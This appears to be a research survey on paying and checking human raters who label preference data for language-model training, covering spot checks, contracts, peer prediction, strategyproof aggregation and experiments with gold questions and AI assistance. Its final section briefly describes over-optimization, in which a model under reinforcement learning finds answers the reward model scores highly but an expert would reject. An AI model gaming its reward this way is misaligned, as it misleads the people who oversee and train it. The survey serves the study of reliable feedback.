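Raters who know that an expert may check their work, and that their pay depends on the verdict, can change how carefully they work. Estimates of how precisely a given number of checks measures a rater leave this out, because they treat the rater's care as fixed. Game theory analyses what each person would do in their own interest, given the rules and everyone else's behaviour. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Some game-theoretic models describe raters who want to save effort, and others describe raters who want to steer the trained language model towards their own preferences.

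### When care pays

Suppose that judging a comparison carefully costs the rater e more in time and effort than clicking carelessly. Care raises the chance of passing a check by d, a pass earns a bonus of b, and the developer checks each label with probability φ. Care then raises the rater's expected earnings by φbd, so it pays when

φ · b · d ≥ e.

Let e be $0.40, the pay for an extra minute's work at $24 an hour, and let d be 0.3. With a $4 bonus, care raises the expected bonus on a checked label by $1.20, so the developer has to check one label in three. With an $8 bonus, checking one in six is enough. A careful rater who passes 80% of checks earns an average bonus of $1.07 per label under either scheme, so the larger bonus saves the expert's time without costing more in bonuses.

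Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, derive the same condition for students who grade one another's essays while teaching assistants check some of the grades. Their scheme gives a constant reward for unchecked work, which doesn't affect the condition because students receive it whether or not they grade carefully.

When a check compares the rater's label with an expert's, d can be calculated from the commitment model. A fully committed rater agrees with the expert with probability (1 + c̄)/2 and a guessing rater with probability 1/2, so the difference, d, is c̄/2. The example therefore assumes a c̄ of 0.6. If c̄ were 0.26, the value for Anthropic's crowdworkers if all of them were fully attentive, a $4 bonus would induce care only if the developer checked at least 77% of labels. On questions where most careful non-experts believe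 something false, d is negative, and a bonus for agreeing with the expert rewards guessing over care.

Guessing may not be the most profitable way to avoid work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compare careful rating with the best strategy that takes no effort. If always choosing the longer answer passes 57% of checks, d (the difference in pass rates between the two strategies) falls from 0.3 to 0.23, and with a $4 bonus the developer has to check 43% of labels. If a chatbot agrees with the expert as often as a careful rater does, and consulting it takes no effort, d is zero and no bonus will make the rater read the answers. The developer would then not need the rater's effort and could ask the chatbot directly.

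### What limits bonuses and penalties

In principle, a developer could make φ as small as it liked by raising the bonus. With a $400 bonus, the condition requires only one check in 300 labels. But the rater's income would then be less predictable. A careful rater who judges 1,000 labels a week would earn about $1,070 in weekly bonuses under the $4 scheme, with a standard deviation of $56. Under the $400 scheme, the average is the same, but the standard deviation is $650, and the rater gets no bonus in about one week in 14. Most people would want higher average pay to accept that risk.

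Penalties could replace bonuses, because the condition depends only on the difference in pay between passing and failing. Withholding $4 works as well as adding $4, as long as the developer owes the rater that much. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that harsh punishment would make even rare checks effective, but that pay can't fall below zero in most real settings. If a rater earns $1 per label and can lose only that dollar, care is worth at most $0.30 to the rater, less than the $0.40 it costs, even if the expert checks every label.

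The developer can increase the penalty by withholding pay for a whole batch or by ending the rater's contract. But careful raters fail some checks too. If careful raters pass 80% of checks and face ten a week, dismissing anyone who fails one check would remove 89% of the careful raters in the first week. The developer therefore has to judge raters on many checks before imposing a severe penalty.

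The checks also have to look like ordinary work, because a rater who recognises them can take care only on those, and the bonus then does not improve the rater's other answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* therefore requires gold questions to have a format similar to the other items.

### Binary and linear contracts

A developer can base a rater's pay on the results of n checks in two simple ways. A binary contract pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the rater passes at least a set number of checks. A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks passed. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal case in which the developer observes the rater's commitment η directly and pays a fixed wage for the level it wants.

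In the model, the rater's satisfaction is the value they place on the wage minus the effort that η takes. The rater can choose any η between 0 and 1, and effort becomes harder to supply as η rises. The rater is also risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $0 or $200. The developer's payoff is the value of the labels minus the wage. Chance affects which checks a careful rater passes, and the rater wants extra pay for bearing this risk, so the developer earns less than in the ideal case. This loss is roughly proportional to the variance of the pay.

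| Contract | Loss is proportional to | Loss with 400 checks as a share of the loss with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1/√(n log n) | 44% |
| Linear | 1/n | 25% |

The slow improvement of the binary contract is surprising, because the errors of an ordinary statistical test shrink exponentially with the number of checks. If a test wrongly failed 5% of careful raters whose effort was fixed after 100 checks, it would fail only about one in 2,000 after 400 checks with the same pass mark. But a rater who can adjust their effort won't stay far above the pass mark, where the bonus is almost certain and extra care adds almost nothing to the expected pay. They ease off until a little more effort would raise their chance of the bonus just enough to be worthwhile. Liu and colleagues show that, with n checks, the rater settles about √(log n/n) above the mark. At that distance, the chance of missing the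 bonus shrinks only as 1/√(n log n).

Under a linear contract, every extra pass earns the same amount, and the variance of an average falls as 1/n. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can improve on that rate. But the rates leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to work out which contract is cheaper at 50 checks.

The ranking of contracts also depends on how raters choose their effort. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that binary contracts do best, with an exponentially shrinking loss, when people can choose only among a few separate levels of effort. They consider a continuous choice more natural for labelling. But a rater might have only three habits (reading both answers, skimming them, or clicking without looking), and a pass mark between reading and skimming would then work well. If the rater is indifferent to risk, a linear contract matches the ideal case with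 even a single check, provided the pay can vary enough.

Better checks reduce the loss under either contract. In the model, the information that one check gives about η is

I = c²/(1 − c²η²),

where c is c̄ for an expert's check and 1 − δ for a repeated item. At η = 0.9, a repeated item with δ = 0.02 gives 4.3 units of information, and an expert's check with c̄ = 0.5 gives 0.31. A linear contract based on expert checks would therefore need about 14 times as many of them for the same loss. If raters repeat themselves as rarely as the returning Prolific participants did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and δ is 0.64, a repeated item gives only 0.14 units and the expert's check is more informative.

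Liu and colleagues take these figures as support for paying raters by self-consistency, but in their model a rater can save effort only by guessing. A rater who always chooses the longer answer repeats 100% of their labels, while a fully careful rater with δ = 0.02 repeats 99%. Care lowers the pass rate in this case, so d is negative and a self-consistency bonus rewards raters for not reading the answers. Basing pay on repeated items would therefore be risky without some checks against an expert.

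### Paying raters for agreeing with one another

Peer prediction pays a rater according to how their labels compare with other raters' labels, so it needs no expert. In its simplest form, two raters judge the same pair and each earns a bonus if they match. If everyone else labels carefully, a rater who does the same is more likely to match, so careful labelling can be an equilibrium. But everyone clicking on the left-hand answer is also an equilibrium, and it produces a match every time with no effort.

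Later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, estimated from the same raters' labels on different items. If every rater always clicks left, they match 100% of the time, but chance agreement is also 100%, so they earn nothing. Two careful raters who each choose the better answer 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, match on 68% of pairs. If the better answer is equally often on either side, chance agreement is 50%, so they earn 18% of the bonus.

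Unfortunately, raters who always choose the longer answer do even better. They always agree, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, so chance agreement is again 50% and they earn 50% of the bonus. They can do this without talking to one another, because all of them can see which answer is longer.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this problem. They consider mechanisms that use only the raters' reports and don't need to know in advance how those reports are distributed. Suppose an easily observed feature of the answers, such as length, has the same statistical pattern across raters as their careful judgments would have. The mechanism then pays the same for either, so raters are all better off if they all report the feature, which takes less effort. No such mechanism can therefore guarantee that raters prefer the outcome in which they work carefully and report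 honestly.

### Whether to add peer prediction to spot checks

Since an expert can tell careful labels from long ones, a developer might spot-check some labels and use peer prediction to pay for the others. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this combination usually requires at least as many expert checks as spot-checking alone.

In the earlier example, with a $4 bonus and a fixed payment for unchecked labels, the developer had to check 33% of labels. Suppose a careful rater passes 80% of checks, and a rater who always picks the longer answer passes 50%. The developer now replaces the fixed payment with $1 for matching another rater. If everyone else picks the longer answer, a rater who starts to read carefully will match them only half the time. On each unchecked label, reading carefully costs this rater $0.40 in effort and $0.50 in lost payments. The developer now has to check 53%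 of labels to make careful reading worth more to the rater than picking the longer answer.

Alternatively, the developer could leave that equilibrium in place but make sure that every rater would earn more if they all took care. Careful raters match on 68% of pairs, so if everyone took care, each would lose $0.32 per unchecked label. To make up for this loss and the extra effort, the developer would have to check 47% of labels. With a fixed payment, checking 33% is enough, whatever the other raters do.

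Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that their theorem covers every peer-prediction mechanism they knew of that works without advance knowledge of the reports, although some of these also need a symmetric scoring rule. They aimed to minimise expert checks and ignored the cost of rewards. Ignoring that cost makes sense when the rewards are grades or online badges, but not when they are wages.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues wanted to reconcile this result with simulations in which peer prediction had performed well. They define the spot check equivalence of a mechanism as the share of tasks an expert would have to check to produce equally useful scores. A value of 0.5 means the mechanism does as well as an expert who checks half the tasks.

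*Spot Check Equivalence* identifies three reasons for the different results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown add up payments item by item, while the favourable simulations rank raters and pay by rank, which can produce more effort for the same money. The earlier paper also fixes the size of the payments, although a developer could check less by paying more per check. Finally, it assumes that all raters who make no effort see the same easily observed signal. *Spot Check Equivalence* argues that the theorem's premises already give peer prediction a value of zero, so it is unsurprising that adding it doesn't help.

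In the numerical example, peer prediction can also lower the cost of keeping raters careful. If everyone else is already careful, a rater who switches to the length rule matches them 50% of the time instead of 68%. The $1 matching payment then gives the rater a reason to stay careful, so the developer has to check only 22% of labels instead of 33%. But if the workforce is already careless, peer prediction makes it harder to get raters to become careful.

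*Spot Check Equivalence* simulated 50 raters who each judged 50 of 500 tasks, with five raters on each task and four possible answers. It took the error rates of careful workers from an MTurk dataset. When raters made 60% of the maximum effort, simple matching worked better than having an expert check 60% of tasks. Two more elaborate kinds of mechanism were slightly less effective than having an expert check half the tasks. At low effort, peer prediction was of little use because each rater's score depended on other people's careless answers. The more elaborate mechanisms improved as each rater did more tasks.

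These figures assume that careless raters answer at random and independently, so no simulated rater can judge by answer length or consult a chatbot. Xu, Zhang and colleagues concede that signals requiring little effort may still be the basis for a very strong critique. In their example, a person labelling a language model's answers can judge how authoritative an answer sounds far more easily than whether it is true. The objection from 2016 therefore still applies to preference labels. Payment by rank, which they prefer, has another weakness, because a rater can sometimes improve their chance of coming first by taking risks instead of reporting honestly.

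Some mechanisms make peer comparisons more robust but depend on stronger assumptions. *Spot Check Equivalence* describes one that pays high-effort raters for predicting what less careful raters will say. A rater might report that answer B is correct but that most people will choose A. This assumes that raters who understand the correct answer also understand the tempting mistake.

Another scheme, which Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown discuss, arranges raters in layers. Experts check only the top layer, and each lower layer earns its bonuses by matching the layer above. If the top layer has enough reason to be careful, so does every layer below. In the running example, a careful rater matches another careful rater 68% of the time, and a rater using the length rule matches one 50% of the time, so d is 0.18. A bonus of about $2.22 on every label would be enough to make careful work worthwhile.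 But the developer would have to buy more than one label per item, and the raters would have to know which layer they were in.

### Raters who want to steer the model

Raters may also care about what the trained model will do. An activist might want it to favour one side of a dispute, or a company's employees might rate a competitor's product badly. Such raters may judge every pair carefully and then report a false preference to move the model in the direction they want.

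Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is strategyproof if honest labelling is the best choice for every rater, whatever labels the others submit. They assume that a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. They also assume that each rater wants the final model to maximise their own reward, while the developer wants to maximise the average reward across raters.

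The numbers in one of their examples can be applied to two raters, Dana, who cares only about brevity, and Eli, who cares only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters label honestly, A gives an average reward of 0.5 and B gives 0.375, so the developer trains the model to produce A. But if Dana labels as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes brevity, her feigned dislike cancels Eli's preference. Only brevity then counts, so the model produces B. Dana's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Eli's falls from 0.5 to 0.

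Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are open to such manipulation. They prove that, for one of the methods, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The exaggeration gives that rater a large influence over which answer is chosen.

In the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses a classic theorem that a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. If the rule follows one rater and all the others want something else, it serves only one person in k. For a team of 40 raters, as InstructGPT had, the bound would be 1/40 of the best average reward. Raters with similar preferences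 would lose much less.

The researchers' remedy gives up exact strategyproofness. The developer estimates each rater's feature weights separately, with a margin of error for each estimate. It then takes the median weight for each feature across raters and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within the margins. The researchers call this method Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is a standard way to infer the weights from labels.

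Using the median of raters' preferences limits how much a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three raters assign brevity a weight of 1, 2 and 9. Their average is 4 and their median is 2. If the third rater acts as if their weight were 900, the average rises to 301, but the median stays at 2. However, the median underrates the honest preference of someone who cares a great deal. As more raters join, the median approaches the average only if their preferences are spread evenly around the average.

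With d now standing for the number of features and n for the number of labels from each rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halve the temptation. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding raters shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of raters doubles, the developer needs four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total, to keep the second term constant.

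The guarantee also requires known features, linear rewards, and models that can produce every combination of feature values within set ranges. A real language model may not meet the last condition if, for example, it can't make an answer much shorter without making it less complete. Each rater's examples must also cover all the models that false labels could produce, whereas ordinary results about learning from feedback require coverage only of the best model. These conditions are far from current practice, in which developers usually pool everyone's labels and train a neural network on them.

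Expert checks give limited protection against a rater like Dana, because an expert can't prove that she secretly likes warm answers. They help more when a rater can steer the model only by making a false factual claim. A developer can also limit any one person's influence by capping the number of labels each person supplies.

### Learning whom to trust over time

A developer that collects feedback repeatedly can give more weight to raters whose earlier judgments proved accurate. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) model raters who want as much weight as possible. Each rater reports a probability that one answer is right. The platform combines the reports and later learns whether that answer was right.

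A poorly designed weighting rule encourages raters to exaggerate. In one example, a report within 0.2 of the truth (which is 0 or 1) earns a weight of 1, a report within 0.5 earns 0.5, and anything else earns 0. A rater who believes there is a 0.6 probability that the truth is 1 expects a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected weight to 0.6, because it earns full weight whenever the truth is 1.

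Hao and Duan instead multiply each rater's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α controls how fast the weights change. A rater who believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected error to 0.28, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.40. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected weight. They also show that expectation-maximization isn't truthful in this setting, because raters can appear reliable by copying the majority.

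Over T rounds with N raters, the total squared error of the combined forecasts exceeds that of the best single rater by at most 3√(T ln N/2). The average excess per round therefore approaches zero as T grows, though perhaps slowly. With 50 raters, the formula guarantees an average excess below 0.05 only after about 7,000 rounds, or about 135 years of weekly updates. The actual excess may be far smaller, but the guarantee is useful only to a platform that updates much more often than weekly.

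The method also needs the truth about every prompt. Hao and Duan's examples are questions about road traffic and radio channels, where road sensors or transmission records can later show what was true. They say that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks this kind of verification. An earlier version, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), suggested learning the correct preference from customers' experience, but customers' reactions would be a poor substitute for the truth if customers liked flattery. The simulation in that version used randomly generated preferences and answers.

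A developer could apply the same squared-error rule to the items that an expert checks. Honest reports would still minimise a rater's expected error if the expert chose items at random and the rater expected the expert to be right. But with fewer checked items, the developer would take longer to find the best raters.

### When most of the crowd may be unreliable

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, ask how many items a manager has to judge when most raters may be unreliable or hostile. The crowd rates a large collection of items, and the manager wants to keep nearly all the good ones and few bad ones. A share α of the raters is reliable, but the manager doesn't know who they are. The others can submit any ratings and collude.

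If α is below one half, the hostile raters may determine the majority vote. The crowd's ratings alone can't solve this problem, because several hostile groups could each imitate a consistent group of reliable people with different opinions. The manager therefore rates a small random sample of items. The algorithm uses the crowd's ratings to estimate which items each rater would consider best, with a constraint that limits how many unrelated patterns the estimates can contain. It then uses the manager's ratings to choose among the patterns.

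This addresses the earlier failure of expectation-maximization, which ranked Ana last because Ben and Cal shared a shortcut and outvoted her. The developer could use a few of the manager's own ratings to learn that Ana's pattern was better, and then use her ratings on items the manager had never seen.

Let β be the share of good items and ε the share of errors that the manager will tolerate. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are

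1/(βε²) ratings by the manager and 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings by each rater.

Neither grows with the number of items or raters, so a larger collection doesn't add to the manager's work. If half the items are good, half the raters are reliable and the tolerance is 10%, the first formula gives 200 ratings by the manager and the second gives 160,000 by each rater. These are upper bounds with the constants left out, so a real crowd might need far fewer. They show that a small amount of trusted judgment can be enough in principle, but a developer can't use them to set a budget.

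The result depends on the reliable raters judging items roughly as the manager does. If every non-expert believes a fluent falsehood, α is effectively zero on that question, and the algorithm has no reliable ratings to find. Where ratings depend on taste, the algorithm will favour raters who share the manager's taste and treat the rest as unreliable. The method also assumes that the manager's ratings are sound, which is reasonable for checking programs but doubtful for replies to psychiatric patients.

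### Which claims to audit

Economists have long studied when to pay for verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considers a contract between two people that depends on something only one of them can see for free. For example, a borrower knows how much a business has earned, but the lender can find out only by paying for an audit.

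If borrowers could repay less by reporting low earnings and the lender never audited, every borrower would report low earnings. If the lender cannot audit at random, the best contract under Townsend's assumptions resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower owes a fixed repayment, and the lender audits only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. Auditing borrowers who pay in full would waste money, because they owe the same amount however much they earned and so gain nothing by lying. Townsend also shows that random audits can sometimes do better, since the possibility of an audit may be enough to deter a false claim.

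For developers, this suggests auditing the claims that benefit the rater who makes them. A rater may earn more by reporting that an item took 40 minutes, or avoid work by marking it as impossible to judge. These claims deserve more checks than a report that brings the rater nothing. Preference labels are harder to target because a rater usually gets the same pay for choosing A or B. The rater might not have read both answers, but either choice equally implies that they did.

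Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that making the probability of a check depend on raters' reports might expose coordinated shortcuts more efficiently. For example, a developer might check more labels from raters who nearly always choose the longer answer. Raters who learned of this rule could avoid the extra checks by occasionally choosing the shorter answer, so some checks would have to remain random.

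### Whether the developer will keep checking

The spot-check condition assumes the developer announces a checking rate and keeps to it. But if the prospect of checks has already made every rater careful, the developer gains little by checking the labels once they arrive. Suppose auditing a batch costs $20, and discovering a careless batch is worth $200 because the developer can replace the labels. A developer that decides afresh for each batch will audit only if it believes more than 10% of batches are careless.

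If fewer than 10% of batches are careless, the developer stops auditing and raters have no reason to stay careful. If more than 10% are, it audits everything and raters are better off being careful again. In equilibrium, 10% of batches are careless and the developer audits just often enough to make raters indifferent between care and carelessness. In this model, a larger bonus lets the developer audit less often but doesn't reduce carelessness, because the 10% depends on the developer's costs and benefits.

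A developer does better if it can commit to an audit rate. It can set the rate slightly above e/(bd), so that raters are always better off being careful, and keep auditing even though the audits rarely find anything. A vendor contract that specifies the number of checks, or an outside auditor with a fixed budget, could make this commitment credible. Managers may be tempted to cut the audit budget when audits find few problems, although the audits may be the reason there are so few.

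### How real raters compare with the models

The best field evidence for spot checks comes from classrooms. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a grading system that combined student graders with occasional checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years of a large course. But the students were earning grades, knew the subject from the course, and may have cared about being fair to classmates. Paid raters who compare thousands of chatbot answers have different reasons to be careful.

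Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. A developer cannot learn from these studies how often raters of language models would settle on length or confidence as a shared shortcut.

Hao and Duan cite studies of MTurk workers who lied about their experience or devices to get better-paid tasks. This is some evidence for models in which workers seek money, but not for the assumption that they try to steer the language model being trained. Neither Hao and Duan nor Kleine Buening and colleagues document a paid rater who falsified preferences to influence a language model. The risk is easier to imagine on a public voting site, where companies and their supporters have an interest in the outcome.

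For preference labels, the quantities in the spot-check condition are mostly guesses. A developer would need to know how much effort careful reading takes, how much it improves a rater's chance of passing a check, and how likely the rater thinks a check is. The rater's estimate may differ from the true rate, especially if the rater is new and has never seen a bonus or a penalty. To use the contract models, the developer would also need to know how strongly raters dislike uncertain pay and whether they adjust their effort gradually or switch between a few habits.

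The work on contracts and strategic raters relies on proofs and simulations, except for a trial with bonuses on Prolific in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. A developer could test the spot-check condition by randomly assigning raters to different bonuses and announced checking rates, then having experts judge a separate sample of everyone's labels. If the condition holds, doubling the bonus and halving the checking rate should leave the error rate about the same. If raters respond more to frequent feedback than to rare large payments, the group with more checks should make fewer errors.

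## Experiments in which expert checking is rationed

A developer with limited expert hours can use them to learn which raters work carefully or to correct the labels most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried versions of both, but most of the trials are small and few used a human expert.

### Gold questions on Prolific

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports a trial with 90 raters on Prolific. To find questions with clear answers, the researchers ran a reward model over a public preference dataset and kept the pairs for which the model's implied probability that answer A is better was furthest from one half. The model looked reliable on such pairs in a separate test. On most of the six datasets tested, it matched over 90% of the human labels for the tenth of pairs with the most extreme probabilities. This method takes almost no expert time, although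 the researchers suggest that experts could remove unsuitable questions before use.

The researchers compared these gold questions with a common survey attention check, an item with an instruction such as "Please select the first option". For each kind of question, they compared raters who answered every such question correctly with raters who got at least one wrong, measuring both groups' accuracy on ordinary pairs. The gap was larger for the gold questions, so they were the better way to separate good raters from bad ones.

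An instruction stands out, so a rater who skims can obey it and go back to skimming. Gold questions also have a built-in advantage in this comparison because, like the ordinary pairs, they test whether the rater picks the answer most people would pick. A careful rater with unusual tastes may do badly on both.

The paper takes the larger gap as a sign that gold questions influence raters' behaviour more. But the gap could be just as large if no rater changed how they worked, because the questions may only separate raters who were already careful from those who were already careless. To find out whether gold questions improve labels, a developer would have to randomly assign raters to work with or without them and compare the average accuracy of everyone in each group.

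A perfect score also becomes harder to achieve as the number of questions grows. On ten clear questions, a rater with η = 0.95 gets everything right 78% of the time, and one with η = 0.6 does so 11% of the time. On 50 questions, the careful rater's chance falls to 28%. The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred gold questions, because workers can learn to exploit a small set. A developer who follows this advice therefore needs a pass mark below 100%.

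Like other easy gold questions, these are a weak test of a rater's skill on hard items. They also reflect the reward model's biases. If the model assigns high confidence to an answer because it is much longer, a rater who always chooses the longer answer will pass.

### Feedback to raters

Identifying a weak rater is useful only if the developer can replace or teach them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators who worked for IBM from May 2024 to May 2025. Both groups created long conversations with a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. They wrote difficult questions, corrected the chatbot's answers and marked the passages that supported them.

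IBM had hired the first group itself, paid them by the hour, and let them talk directly with the researchers. The second group worked for an outside annotation service, which paid them by the task and relayed all instructions and feedback through a representative. The first group produced better conversations, but fewer and less varied ones. They also spent more time on the task and liked the software better.

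Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the difference in quality to the closer feedback. However, people paid by the hour can work slowly without losing income, and this alone could explain why the hourly group produced fewer but better conversations. The two groups also came from different employers, and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. The study therefore supports OpenAI's decision to talk to its raters after 2019, but doesn't isolate the effect of talking to them.

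Feedback may also help less with preference labels. A reviewer can point to the sentence that went wrong in a conversation, but has nothing to correct when a rater picks answer A without giving a reason.

### Sending people the labels a model doubts

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label a whole dataset and used people to correct part of it. Their method, whose name stands for Reinforcement Learning from Targeted Human Feedback, works in rounds:

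1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following short written instructions.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then ranks the pairs by how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. A large lead means that the label fits the general pattern. A small or negative lead means that it doesn't.
3. At the very bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts GPT-4o most strongly, the method reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label the pairs just above these.
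4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the GPT-4o labels near the top of the ranking. The next round starts from this model's ranking.

The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's conversations and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. People labelled 6% of the first dataset and 7% of the second. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% for the conversations and from 78.8% to 88.0% for the summaries. The final reward model then relabelled the full datasets, and the researchers used the result to train language models with DPO. The table gives these models' win rates against the same model before DPO, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge:

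| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with the same number of human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF did slightly better than full human labelling in both cases. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because their method leaves out noisy human labels. However, the lead is only two points, and a language model judged the outputs. The lead may therefore also reflect preferences that GPT-4o and Claude share.

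Targeting may account for less of the gain than the method's name suggests. Without repeating the human labels or filtering GPT-4o's labels, five rounds of targeting raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on the conversations and 1.3 on the summaries. With both steps, the gains were 12.7 and 9.0 points. Human labels on random pairs raised accuracy by about one point on the conversations and two on the summaries, so targeting alone seems to have done no better than random selection. A fairer test would apply the same repetition and filtering to the random labels.

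The method is meant for specialists in a customer's organisation, but the experiment appears to use the human labels already in the two datasets, which came from non-experts. An accuracy of 90% is also surprisingly high for Anthropic's conversations. If a quarter of the labels were coin flips, no model could predict more than 87.5% of all the labels, so the test labels were probably cleaner than those a developer would collect.

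Reversing labels without human review is risky when the first labeller has a systematic bias. If GPT-4o usually prefers confident answers, the reward model will learn this preference, and the labels at the bottom of the ranking will include the few cases where GPT-4o correctly chose a more cautious answer. As a safeguard, people check a sample from the top of the ranking, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. This check would reveal a gross misunderstanding of the task, but not a moderate bias.

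### Choosing between human and AI raters

A developer can collect human and AI judgments separately and use whichever seems more trustworthy on each item, instead of correcting an AI rater. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls this hybridization. It can work only if people and models make different mistakes and the developer can tell whose judgment to use.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions on 3,957 items with known answers. They recruited 416 raters from Prolific, had at least three judge each item, and took the most common answer. Depending on the item, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether a factual claim was right.

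The first condition held. The raters were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3%, but often on different ones. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would therefore have been right on 78.0%. Pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini also offered more room for improvement than pairing the two models, because the models' mistakes overlapped more.

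The second condition failed. The researchers tried choosing the answer from whichever of the human and the model was more confident, using the human answer whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and predicting from both confidence scores which of the two was right. They compared these rules across 260 combinations of datasets, raters, models and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, that rule was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using only the human or only the model, whichever was better.

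Sonnet's stated confidence was too weak a guide to which of its answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, agreement among the human raters scored only 64%. Agreement among three raters can take very few values, so collecting more ratings per item might give a better signal, at a higher cost.

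These raters were not specialists, and the items came from datasets that are difficult for both people and models. An expert's judgment could be a more useful second source, but the developer would still have to decide when to ask for it, and asking only when the model is uncertain would miss the errors it makes with high confidence.

### AI critics and other help for raters

A critic is a language model that points out possible faults in an answer so that a person can judge it better. An early example is OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which wrote critiques of code. If critics worked in general, non-experts could do some of an expert's checking. Later studies of AI assistance on a wider range of tasks have had less encouraging results.

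Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In the first, Sonnet gave the rater up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. To discourage blind trust, the interface showed the answers in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence in them. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in answers where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

| Raters' accuracy | Without help | With help |
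|---|---|---|
| All items, Sonnet's suggestions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| All items, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Sonnet gets wrong, Sonnet's suggestions | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini gets wrong, Gemini's subtasks | 36.2% | 21.8% |

The raters corrected far fewer of the models' mistakes, but overall accuracy hardly changed because their accuracy on items the model got right rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's. The share of items that both the raters and Sonnet got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%. A developer who used agreement between people and models as a sign of quality would therefore have thought the labels were improving.

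Offering alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on deception items and 16% of the time on values items. With Gemini, the raters had little left to do. On one cultural knowledge dataset, it had already answered 96% of the subtasks.

Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so the raters with and without help may have differed in other ways. The assistants couldn't search the web, which may help explain why Sonnet's suggestions lowered accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26 points. On a dataset about bias, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

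AI assistance may help raters more when it leaves out the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues report that raters in the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* relied on the AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its own conclusion. They also suggest asking raters for their judgment before showing them any advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two further studies of assisted judges, likewise finds it hard to help people who have seen the output of an AI that is usually but not always right.

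A developer could test a critic by planting known errors in some answers and measuring how many of those errors raters catch with and without the critic. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a rater who copies a good critic will score well without adding anything to the critic's judgment.

### Renewing expert supervision during training

In all of these methods, the developer collects the labels before training. But as reinforcement learning proceeds, the language model starts to produce answers unlike those the raters saw. It may find answers that the reward model scores highly but an expert would not, which is called over-optimization. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how much expert feedback it takes to keep correcting the reward model as this happens.

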